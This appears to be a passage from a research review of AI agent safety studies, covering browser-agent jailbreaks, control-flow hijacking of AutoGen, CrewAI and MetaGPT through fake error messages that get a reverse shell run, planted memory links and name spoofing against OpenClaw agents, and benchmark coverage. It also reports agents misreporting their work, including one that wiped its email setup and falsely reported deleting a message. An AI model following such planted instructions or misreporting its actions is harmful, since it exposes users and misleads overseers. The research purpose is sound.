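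Easy swapping can also lead to unfair comparisons. Boisvert and colleagues report that attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 2.7% of the time with a malicious user and 39.1% with a malicious product catalogue, and they attribute the difference to the change in threat model. But their detailed results show that the scaffold and tasks also changed, from a tool-calling agent working for an airline to a ReAct agent working for a retailer.

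Newer models resist some browser attacks much better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. But in the browser tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), 24.8% of injections against GPT-5.2 still succeeded.

### BrowserART: the same harm in chat and in a browser

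*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) tests whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it as a browser agent. Its benchmark, BrowserART, has 100 harmful requests, each with a chat version and a browser version. Most of the browser versions run on synthetic websites, so the agent can send a phishing email without anyone receiving it. The agent ran on the OpenHands scaffold, which used BrowserGym to control the browser and gave the model each page as an accessibility tree.

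The table shows how many of the 100 requests each model attempted. For the middle column, the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat request.

| Model | Chat | Chat after a long page | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 7 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 3 | 13 |
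| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 1 | 10 |

A long prompt alone does not explain the gap. When a later version of the experiment gave the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, the models still refused about as often as in chat.

However, the chat and browser tests differ in more than the scaffold. A chat request to write a manipulative email to "someone" becomes a request to send one to a named person. The judge also looks at different evidence in the browser tests, such as text typed into a website or the agent's descriptions of its actions.

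A refusal ends a chat but may not end an agent's run. Kumar and colleagues show trajectories in which the model apologised up to five times and then carried on with the task. Each run allowed up to ten steps, and a model with an independent 95% chance of refusing at each step would refuse all ten only about 60% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows how a loop can turn occasional compliance into a high attack success rate. *DTap* describes a browser agent that did the reverse, submitting spam and then stating that it could not help with spam.

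### How much of the gap comes from the scaffold?

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added parts of OpenHands to GPT-4o one at a time. They ran ten harmful requests three times each. A "clear refusal" means the model refused and took no action.

| Setup | Clear refusals (of 30) | Harmful tasks completed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 30 | No browser |
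| Request also placed in the system prompt | 28 | No browser |
| Plus actions chosen one step at a time | 22 | No browser |
| Plus page observations and action history (the full agent) | 16 | 10 |
| Full agent, without rewording the request | 20 | 10 |
| Full agent, on real websites | 3 | 1 |

The model stayed the same, so the scaffold and its browser environment account for the drop from 30 clear refusals to 16. The experiment is too small to show reliably how much each component contributed. Placing the request in the system prompt, which Chiang and colleagues describe as a significant risk, changed only two runs. Each component's effect could also depend on the order in which the components were added.

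The last row shows how synthetic websites can distort a test. On real sites, the agent clearly refused far less often but also completed far fewer harmful tasks, perhaps because the pages were harder to use.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt more cleanly. With the same model and requests, adding an agent role, tool-use instructions and tool descriptions cut the refusal rate from 58% to 3%. This is strong evidence that prompt and format alone can reduce refusals, even though dummy tools had little effect in BrowserART.

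How often an agent attempts harmful tasks still depends heavily on its model's training. In BrowserART, the same scaffold added 62 harmful attempts for GPT-4o but only 9 for Claude 3 Opus and 8 for Llama 3.1. The smaller increases are probably not due to a lack of skill, since every agent had passed a check on ten harmless tasks, though that is a short test. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports an even wider range among models trained to use computers. On one set of harmful tasks, Fara-7B refused 94.2% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused 3.8%.

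Assigning a fixed percentage of the gap to the scaffold therefore makes little sense. For GPT-4o, the agent's prompt, format and loop probably caused most of the gap, but they did so because the model's refusal training did not carry over to that setting. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, noting that refusal training tends to use short conversations and may include few browser tasks.

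### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Later studies find similar gaps, though none reruns BrowserART's requests in the same scaffold on a current model. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five open models matched requests with and without tools. With tools available, the models made unsafe tool calls on between 11% (Command-R-7B) and 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the harmful requests they refused in chat. Changing the system prompt altered the gap but did not close it.

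Some chat refusals may have nothing to do with harm. A chatbot might refuse to send a threatening email because it has no email tool, and that reason no longer applies once it has one. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts refusals that cite harm separately from those that cite missing tools. A new version of BrowserART would need to make the same distinction.

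The most recent evidence comes from *SayDo* (2026), which tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on hazardous laboratory and household tasks. The models first responded to the tasks as imagined situations in chat, then carried them out by controlling a simulated robot. On five of the six tasks, the combined rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5–37% in chat to 32–98% in the simulation. On the sixth, it was 3% in chat and 5% in the simulation. Current models can still behave much less safely when they act than when they talk, but these results cannot show how large the gap would be in a browser.

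## Attacking systems built with multi-agent libraries

A browser agent reads hostile text directly from a web page. In a multi-agent system, an agent that has read the page can also pass the text to another agent in a report, and the second agent may treat the text as part of its task. AutoGen, MetaGPT, CAMEL and CrewAI all allow this, but they differ in which agents exchange messages and which one acts next.

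### Roles, messages and turns

In all four libraries, a system prompt gives each agent a role. Some agents also have tools the others lack, so one can browse the web while another can run code.

CAMEL has the simplest arrangement. A task specifier rewrites the person's request in more detail, and then two other agents take turns. The "AI user" gives instructions, and the "AI assistant" carries them out.

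In MetaGPT's simulated software company, five roles act in a fixed order, starting with the product manager. MetaGPT also includes the Data Interpreter, which writes and runs code in a notebook. Safety studies have used the name "MetaGPT" for both, so their results may not be comparable.

AutoGen puts agents in a group chat and offers several rules for choosing the next speaker. Under Round Robin, the agents speak in a set order. Under Selector, a model picks the next agent at each step. Magentic-One also has a central orchestrator, which keeps a ledger of the task to check that the team is on track. In CrewAI, a manager agent delegates work to "coworkers" and uses their answers to decide what to do next.

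### Status reports as a way in

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as the text of a file, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator that cannot open files must rely on the file-reading agent to report that a file is missing or locked, and it plans the next step based on that report. An attacker who can influence the report can therefore influence which agent acts next and what it does.

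Agents often treat each other's messages as trusted analysis, plans or approvals, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that sub-agents typically follow an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently.

Estimates of how easily trust between agents leads to harm vary widely. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it, without a jailbreak. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time.

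### Control-flow hijacking

Triedman and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, tested an attack they call control-flow hijacking. The attacker controls only a file or web page, and the user is the victim. Suppose a user asks the system what is in an email attachment. The file contains a fake error message saying that it can only be viewed by running it as a program, followed by malicious code. The file reader passes this message to the orchestrator, which tells the code executor to run the file.

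This is an example of the confused-deputy problem, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its power on behalf of someone who lacks that power. Here the attacker cannot run code on the user's machine, but the orchestrator can have code run there. By the time the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator, it looks like a legitimate report from a trusted agent.

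The experiment covered AutoGen with three orchestrators, CrewAI with its default manager, and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter. Triedman and colleagues chose these libraries because they can act on a user's files and the web with little setup. They used four models from 2024, three fake error messages and two wordings of the user's request. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 60 runs per orchestrator, model and type of input.

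The malicious code was designed to open a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the user's computer. The researchers altered the code executor to record the attempt instead of carrying it out, and a server listened for any connection that was still made. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to judge the logs but dropped it because it missed too many cases.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate for a malicious local file, then for a malicious web page.

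| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 97% / 58% | 35% / 88% | 97% / 88% | 3% / 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 95% / 65% | 70% / 98% | 70% / 78% | 20% / 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 87% / 73% | 68% / 100% | 77% / 73% | 0% / 60% |
| CrewAI | 68% / 62% | 48% / 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 8% / 90% | 0% / 88% | 0% / 14% | 0% / 2% |

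With GPT-4o, attacks through a local file succeeded far more often against Magentic-One than against the Data Interpreter (97% against 8%), while attacks through a web page succeeded less often (58% against 90%). A group that tested only one type of input would have reached the wrong conclusion about which system was more vulnerable to the other.

However, the reversal may be a labelling error. For Magentic-One, the published averages are 67% for local files and 58% for web pages, but the individual results average 58% for local files and 67% for web pages. The figures for AutoGen's other two orchestrators are also swapped. If the mistake is in the averages, the table above is correct. If it is in the individual results, Magentic-One with GPT-4o scored 58% on local files and 97% on web pages, and was more vulnerable to both than the Data Interpreter. The paper's headline range of 45% to 64%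 for web pages also uses the published averages, so the individual results are safer to cite, with this caveat.

The Data Interpreter's jump from 8% to 90% does not depend on AutoGen's figures, but it is puzzling because the web attack required an extra step. The web page contained instructions to download a file containing the local attack and then view it. Those instructions may have changed how the Data Interpreter opened the file.

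Two further attacks on AutoGen were less successful. One put both the fake error and the malicious code on a single page, and succeeded in 0% to 37% of runs, depending on the model and orchestrator. The other used a screenshot of the original web page, with no readable text, and succeeded in 0% to 65% of runs.

### What the baselines show

In runs with harmless content, the systems read local files at least 96% of the time and web pages at least 86% of the time, averaged by model. Failure to open the content is therefore unlikely to explain low attack success rates.

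When the user openly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never opened one. GPT-4o-mini refused 86% of the time and opened one in 6% of runs. Neither Gemini model ever refused, and they opened one in 37% and 41% of runs. GPT-4o was thus much more dangerous when handling a false error than when given an openly malicious request. The two situations differ in more than the source of the request, though, because running a file to read it sounds far more innocent than opening a reverse shell.

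Triedman and colleagues tried three prompt-injection templates from earlier work, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the orchestrators where they were tested. They conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different kind of attack from indirect prompt injection, but under a broader definition of indirect prompt injection, it is the same kind of attack with more effective wording. The low success rates are still a useful warning to experimenters, because a system that resists three old templates may be vulnerable to another.

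A refusal by one agent often failed to protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file reader wrote its own version. The file reader warned against running the code, but the code executor ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the manager, which then told it to run the code. Counting refusals by individual agents would make these systems look safer than they were.

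The researchers also tested CrewAI with different models for its manager and its other agents. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the manager raised the local attack's success rate from 30% to 68% when the other agents ran on GPT-4o, and from 48% to 70% when they ran on GPT-4o-mini. Triedman and colleagues suggest that stronger orchestrators are better at completing multi-step attacks. But the same change lowered the web attack's success rate from 43% to 30% when the other agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

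### Later tests

These rates are for models that are now two years old, and the later studies discussed here do not repeat the experiment on newer ones. The security company Trail of Bits made such work easier by releasing working demonstrations with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025).

*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) provides the closest comparison of libraries, with 65 attacks run on each of AutoGen and CrewAI. AutoGen rejected 34 (52.3%) and CrewAI 20 (30.8%), so AutoGen looked safer. In the Cornell Tech experiment, however, AutoGen with GPT-4o was more vulnerable than CrewAI to attacks through local files, or through web pages if the labels are wrong. The attacks also differed, since the later study included direct attempts to abuse databases and servers. A ranking of libraries on one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another.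 Some attacks counted as successful were harmless, because the model made up the output of a command it had never run.

### When one of the agents is malicious

Other studies assume a stronger attacker, who can rewrite an agent's role or alter its messages. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced the description of the whole system with a jailbreak and then made harmful requests. They tested CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, another simulated software company, all running on GPT-3.5.

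| System | Agents | Did not refuse | Gave a fully harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 88.9% | 15.3% |
| CAMEL | 2 | 94.4% | 29.2% |
| MetaGPT | 5 | 98.6% | 31.9% |
| ChatDev | 7 | 98.6% | 40.3% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour increases with the number of agents. But each team size they tested came from a different system, with its own roles and prompts. Single agents also had only 5 steps to produce a harmful answer, while the multi-agent systems had 10. To isolate the effect of team size, the researchers would have had to vary the number of agents within one library and keep the number of steps fixed.

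The malicious agent's role also mattered. When the researchers corrupted one ChatDev role at a time, the share of requests that the system did not refuse was 75.0% for the chief executive, 6.9% for the programmer and 0% for the reviewer. These differences may reflect ChatDev's order of work more than the authority of each role, because its stages run in sequence and the reviewer comes late.

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) attacked agents with prompts that gave them malicious personality traits. On harmless tasks with the attack in the user's message, at least one agent behaved dangerously in 94.9% of CAMEL runs and 99.5% of AutoGen runs. In the first round, all agents behaved dangerously in 2.0% of CAMEL runs and 30.6% of AutoGen runs.

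The researchers attribute the difference between CAMEL and AutoGen to how the libraries pass messages, since CAMEL's two working agents never see the user's message directly, while all of AutoGen's agents do. MetaGPT's rate of at least one dangerous agent was only 2.6%, but it rose to 57.0% when the attacker could also edit the agents' system prompts. The MetaGPT figures cover only the documents written by the first three roles in a single round, compared with three rounds for CAMEL and AutoGen.

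The model mattered more than the choice between CAMEL and AutoGen. When the attack was in both the user's message and the system prompts, all agents behaved dangerously in the third round of 28.1% of CAMEL runs and 41.3% of AutoGen runs on harmless tasks. On a smaller set of tasks in AutoGen, the figure was 0% with GPT-4 Turbo, 45.0% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90.0% with Vicuna-13b.

### Faulty agents and team structure

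An agent can also do damage by making mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced errors either by rewriting an agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or by intercepting its messages and corrupting some of the lines. They compared three multi-agent structures on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation.

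| Structure | Systems | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 points |
| Flat | CAMEL, SPP | 10.5 points |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 points |

The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchical systems (12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of error), so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper also covers only two systems per structure. SPP and Self-collaboration ran only the programming task, on which errors did the most damage, which may have made the flat and linear structures look worse.

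Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same problem. If so, the benefit comes from redundancy rather than hierarchy. An experimenter could test this by adding a second programmer to a linear system and having the tester compare the two answers.

The weaker structures could be repaired. Self-collaboration solved 76.2% of programming problems normally, but only 43.3% when the researchers rewrote its programmer agent to be faulty. Its success rate recovered to 75.0% when they told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector to correct messages.

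False status reports also worked against these systems. In one example, a comment claiming that a bug was already fixed led all six systems to accept faulty code. This is good evidence that misplaced trust in reports is not limited to one library, although the tests used only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

### Failures without an attacker

Multi-agent systems also fail when nobody is attacking them, so an attack study needs runs without the attack for comparison. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley, provides the best-known classification of such failures. Based on close study of 150 traces, it identifies 14 types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Human annotators agreed well on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The full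 dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven libraries.

The classification helps researchers describe a failure, but its categories do not show whether the library caused it. *MASLab* (2025), which reimplements many multi-agent methods in one codebase, reports an example from AgentVerse, which requires a model to use a strict format when listing the agents to recruit. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting mistakes made up 22% to 57% of failures, depending on the benchmark. A more forgiving parser might have prevented many of these failures.

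The way agents coordinate can also cause characteristic failures. In case studies from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view, and a sequential pipeline became overconfident because later agents did not check earlier evidence. A list of failures drawn only from failed runs gives little evidence of how common a harmful habit is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its classification, since the same communication problems may also occur in successful runs.

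### Why teams can be less safe than single agents

The strongest recent evidence compares teams with single agents running on the same model. In November 2026, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested five Claude models for *Aligning AI Teams*, using magelab, a multi-agent library they built for the study. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers who could not message each other.

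In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had two goals that could not both be met: treat at least 95% of patients with sepsis, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program treated. A low score therefore reflects a choice to put saving money ahead of treating patients, as well as any lack of skill.

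With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's score was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means the team missed roughly 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model's gap on one task does not predict its gap on another. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

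Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice harm and to try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored an estimated 24.1 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

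This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. Most of the reduction came from the last behaviour, attempting a fix, which is close to the outcome itself. Adjusting for testing alone reduced the difference only to 18.4 points. The explanation also fitted the recommender less well. There, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

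Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. This closed the gap on the sepsis task and nearly closed it on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points below the single agent.

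The researchers chose both programming tasks because an earlier study had found a gap on them, so the results do not show how often teams are less safe in general. The results also cover only one company's models and one library.

### Is it the library or the use of several agents?

None of these studies shows that a risk is specific to multi-agent systems. The evidence is broadest for the danger of false status reports, which misled systems built with several libraries. But Triedman and colleagues did not compare those systems with a single agent that could both read files and run code, and such an agent might be misled by the same fake error. The sepsis study includes a single-agent comparison but covers only one library.

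Other findings seem more specific to the design of each system. CAMEL's low rate of collective misbehaviour probably depends on its task specifier. ChatDev's resistance to a malicious reviewer probably depends on the order in which its agents work, and AgentVerse's formatting failures probably depend on its recruitment step.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one part of the system at a time, with the model and task fixed:

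| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| A team against one agent with all the team's tools | Dividing the work among agents |
| A fixed order against an orchestrator, in the same library | The rule for choosing the next agent |
| The same roles, prompts and order in two libraries | Other defaults of the library |
| The same attack on an early role and a late one | The attacked agent's position |
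| A false status report against a neutral one, with the same malicious file | Trust in status reports |

Attack success rates in AutoGen differed between orchestrators. With GPT-4o-mini, one type of malicious input (the local file, if the results are labeled correctly) succeeded in 35% of runs under Magentic-One, 70% under Selector and 68% under Round Robin. The library, model and agents were the same, so none of these rates describes AutoGen as a whole.

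The third comparison may be impossible for some models. Triedman and colleagues at Cornell Tech could not get Gemini to work with CrewAI, and *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, leaves out the same combination because of compatibility problems. CrewAI's average in the Cornell Tech study therefore covers only OpenAI's models, so a fair comparison with AutoGen should use only those models too.

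## How the available scaffolds steered which risks were studied

Many university safety tests of agents last minutes, use a shell or a browser, and end with a script that checks for a deleted file or a completed attack. The available scaffolds made such tests easy to stage. The scaffolds explain fairly well which risks researchers left out, but not why they chose some feasible risks over others.

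### Why some harms cost more to stage

A scaffold comes with certain tools, a typical length of run, a set of other participants, and some outcomes that a script can check. OpenHands already has a shell and a container, so a researcher who wants to know whether a coding agent will delete files it should keep only has to write a task and a script that looks for the missing files, which might take a day. Studying whether strangers can gradually turn an office assistant against its owner could easily take a year. The researcher would need a mailbox, several people with separate identities, a memory that survives restarts, and months of running time, and could not tell whether the harm had occurred by checking any single file.

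*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* gives figures for one example of such differences. In the ToolEmu benchmark, a language model imitates the tools' responses, so a test takes about 15 minutes instead of roughly 8 hours in a real sandbox. This shortcut reduces accuracy, since human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks.

The tools can also determine whether a risk appears. The same survey describes a study of scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own goals. Removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. A group whose scaffold lacked that tool might have concluded that there was little to study.

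### How two teams chose what to test

When Triedman and colleagues at Cornell Tech chose systems for testing their control-flow hijacking attacks, they left out libraries meant for simulated environments or pure conversation, because these typically don't raise the same concerns about access to a user's sensitive resources. They also kept only systems that worked with little configuration, which excluded many customisable libraries for businesses and developers.

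Only the second rule clearly supports the claim, because under the first the team started with a risk and looked for software that could show it. The second rule made the study cheaper and easier for other groups to reproduce, since default settings are easier to replicate than a custom setup. But it may have excluded the systems where a hijacked agent could do the most damage, such as one connected to a company's payroll.

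OpenAgentSafety started from risks rather than tools. Vijayvargiya and colleagues combined risk categories from earlier taxonomies, then mapped them to actions that an agent could take with a shell, files, Python, a browser and chat. The categories are broad, but the tasks cover only the harms that an agent can cause with these tools. For example, legal violations include submitting an incorrect employment form, and financial loss includes authorising embezzlement to protect a company's reputation. Gradual losses from an agent that keeps renewing bad contracts would also count as financial loss, but they would be much harder to simulate in a single run.

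The team's chat tool shows that researchers can extend a scaffold if a risk matters enough to them. Sotopia made that extension fairly easy. But two projects are a small sample, and the reasons researchers give in their papers may not be the ones that influenced them most.

### What surveys of the field have counted

Several surveys have counted agent safety research by risk, environment or timescale. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* has the broadest count of benchmarks. It covers 40 published between April 2023 and March 2026, and lists some under more than one risk.

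| Main risk tested | Benchmarks | Share peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | 22% |
| Memory and stored state | 7 | 71% |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | 17% |
| Privacy | 6 | 67% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5 | 60% |
| Tool misuse | 5 | 60% |
| Harmful requests | 4 | 25% |
| Pursuing a goal in unacceptable ways | 4 | 50% |
| Harm to the wider environment | 3 | 33% |
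| Robustness | 0 | Not applicable |

The benchmarks cover a wide range of risks in a narrow range of settings. In 34 of the 40, agents worked in sandboxes that the survey ranks as less realistic than containers with real tools. Four used such containers, one used live systems, and one used a language model to imitate the tools. In 26 of the benchmarks, the agent had only a fixed, limited set of tools.

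Research on harm to the wider environment best fits the claim that the available scaffolds steered which risks were studied. This category includes financial liability and attacks on software supply chains, but the three benchmarks concentrate on physical hazards in simulated homes. Household simulators already existed, whereas building a simulated economy of agents, shops and software suppliers would have been a large project.

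Long-running harm is also rare. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorted 116 papers by the time between an attack and its effect. Some papers fit several categories, which gave 144 classifications:

| Time between attack and effect | Classifications |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 63 |
| Later in the same session | 42 |
| In a later session | 21 |
| Slow drift, or a hidden trigger that may fire at any time | 18 |

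About 73% of the classifications concern harm within one session. Only nine (6.3%) concern harm over the two slower timescales that involves the software supply chain, governance or coordination between agents.

One person did all the classification. The survey included 26 recent papers because they addressed areas with little coverage, which would make the imbalance look smaller, but it also assigned ambiguous papers to the faster category, which would make it look larger. Scaffolds cannot have caused the whole imbalance, because 32 of the classifications concern the underlying model, where many attacks need no scaffold.

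Multi-agent research has a similar gap. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, ten of which used deception games or negotiation. In 42 of the works, the set of agents stayed fixed throughout the run, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents. The review found little evidence about how unknown agents join a system, how trust in them changes, or how they lose access. The fixed membership matches how developers use libraries like AutoGen, defining the agents in advance. But a fixed group also makes for a cleaner experiment, so researchers might have chosen it with any software.

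### Easy to stage but rarely studied

How easy a risk is to stage does not fully explain whether researchers studied it. Robustness is easy to test, since a researcher can reword a task in five ways, run every version on any scaffold, and see whether the agent is equally safe each time. But none of the 40 benchmarks had this as its main purpose.

Compaction, in which a scaffold summarises older messages as OpenHands' condenser does, is another example. The summary may leave out an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything". A basic test would need only a safety instruction, a long task and a check at the end. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found no benchmark for this risk, even though agents in real use had already ignored users' constraints and taken destructive actions after compaction.

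Work on multi-agent risks also came well after the software. CAMEL, MetaGPT and AutoGen all appeared in 2023, but of the nine multi-agent benchmarks in the survey, one dates from 2024, six from 2025 and two from early 2026. In October 2025, *A Survey on Agentic Security* still described communication between agents as largely understudied. A suitable scaffold makes a risk easier to study, but researchers still need a reason to study it.

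### Did OpenClaw bring new risks into research?

OpenClaw is a natural test of the claim. It is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and contact through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) dates its public release to November 2025. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that it went viral in late January 2026 and attracted millions of users within weeks.

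OpenClaw has several features that earlier test setups often lacked. It runs continuously, remembers past conversations, and can have lasting access to its owner's email and files. Users can install skills, which are packages of instructions and code for new tasks. If the available scaffolds influence which risks researchers study, studies of these features should have followed quickly.

Safety studies of OpenClaw-style agents did increase, at least in number. A live-lab study appeared in February and the *CLAWSAFETY* benchmark in April. By May, Wang and colleagues could cite two earlier surveys of these agents in their own. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15.

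Much of this attention went to familiar problems. Many of the advisories concerned how OpenClaw checked the safety of commands from their text alone, a weakness that ordinary software can also have. Only one concerned communication between agents.

Skills were a newer target, and *CLAWSAFETY* tests attacks through them as well as through email and web pages. However, Wei and colleagues started every test on a fresh machine and ended it after at most 64 conversation turns. They therefore could not test whether an instruction planted one week would cause harm the next, even though OpenClaw's memory makes this possible.

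Researchers had already attacked agents' memories. AgentPoison planted false entries in them in 2024, and MINJA did so in 2025 using only ordinary user queries. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of 128 papers published up to October 2025, used "memory poisoning" as a search term.

After OpenClaw, researchers studied a different kind of memory. *ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes a defence for personal assistants whose memory persists between tasks. *MemRiskBench* (2026) tests whether agents rely on stored facts that are out of date or do not apply, a risk that needs no attacker. It criticises earlier memory benchmarks for measuring how well agents remember but not when their memories cause harm. However, a university group could probably have run its experiments, which used five small models under controlled conditions, before OpenClaw existed.

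### Two weeks in a live lab

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence that OpenClaw let researchers study new questions. The researchers, led from Northeastern University, ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock, each on its own virtual machine with 20 GB of permanent storage. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, the chat service Discord and an unrestricted shell, and they could rewrite their own instructions.

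For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues present eleven main case studies and five more in which the attempted attacks did not work. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do, so readers can't infer a failure rate from the number of cases.

Some of the failures depended on features that short tests leave out:

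- A person who was not the agent's owner planted a link to a "constitution" in its memory. Outsiders could edit the document later, which gave them continuing influence over the agent. The agent then shared the link with another agent without being asked.
- Two agents that had been told to reply to each other kept talking for at least nine days. The cost was small, at about 60,000 tokens, which is less than some single web pages take up. But one of them also set up a scheduled job with no end date to check for new messages.
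- An attacker changed their Discord name to match the owner's. The agent noticed this in their existing channel, but the trick worked in a new private one.

Other failures could have occurred in an older scaffold. One agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but revealed it when asked to forward the whole message. OpenAgentSafety could reproduce this with a file and a simulated colleague. Another agent gave 124 email records to someone who was not its owner, and this didn't require a long run either.

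The setup also affected the live-lab results. In the first case study, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails because its setup was incomplete. It wiped its local email configuration instead and reported success, although the email was still on the provider's server. This failure might not have happened if the agent had had such a tool.

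The study also tested long-term autonomy less than its length implies. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the features that let agents act on a schedule were unreliable. The agents rarely used them to pursue a goal, even after an update fixed some of the bugs. The study provides good evidence about agents that many people can use over two weeks, but much less about agents that work alone for that long.

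Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks restrict an agent's interactions, permissions and social setting to what researchers can specify and score in advance. The constitution attack supports this because it required an outsider, a lasting memory and a second agent, a combination that a benchmark designer would have had to think of beforehand.

### Other explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is OpenClaw's popularity. It gave researchers millions of potential victims as well as a new scaffold, so they may have studied it because people were using it. A fairer test would use an open scaffold with the same features but few users. MemGPT, a system from 2023, comes close in that it gives agents long-term memory, and for years after it appeared there were few papers on attacks that persist in memory between sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses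 in LLM-Based AI Agents* counted three before its search of May 2025 to April 2026 and six after it. This fits the popularity explanation better than the scaffold explanation.

The models' limited abilities probably also affected which risks were studied. Many OpenAgentSafety runs failed before the agent encountered the risk. In the live lab, which used models from 2026, people still had to install software and help the agents set up email. A two-week study with 2023 models might have recorded little beyond setup failures such as failed logins.

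Dedicated benchmarks for self-replication and resistance to shutdown appeared only in 2025 and 2026. They run in ordinary sandboxes, so a missing scaffold does not explain the delay either. The arrival of models capable of such behaviour could explain it.

There is little evidence about how funding affected which risks were studied. Yang and colleagues acknowledge an Amazon research award and support from an Amazon competition called "Trusted Software Agents". Such a competition gives universities a reason to study coding agents whichever scaffold is available. But their paper is a critical review of multi-agent security, so the funding did not restrict it to code. Funders may have had more influence earlier, by paying for scaffolds that fix bugs and browse websites. In that case, funding would have affected which risks were studied by determining which scaffolds were available, and the two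 explanations would be compatible.

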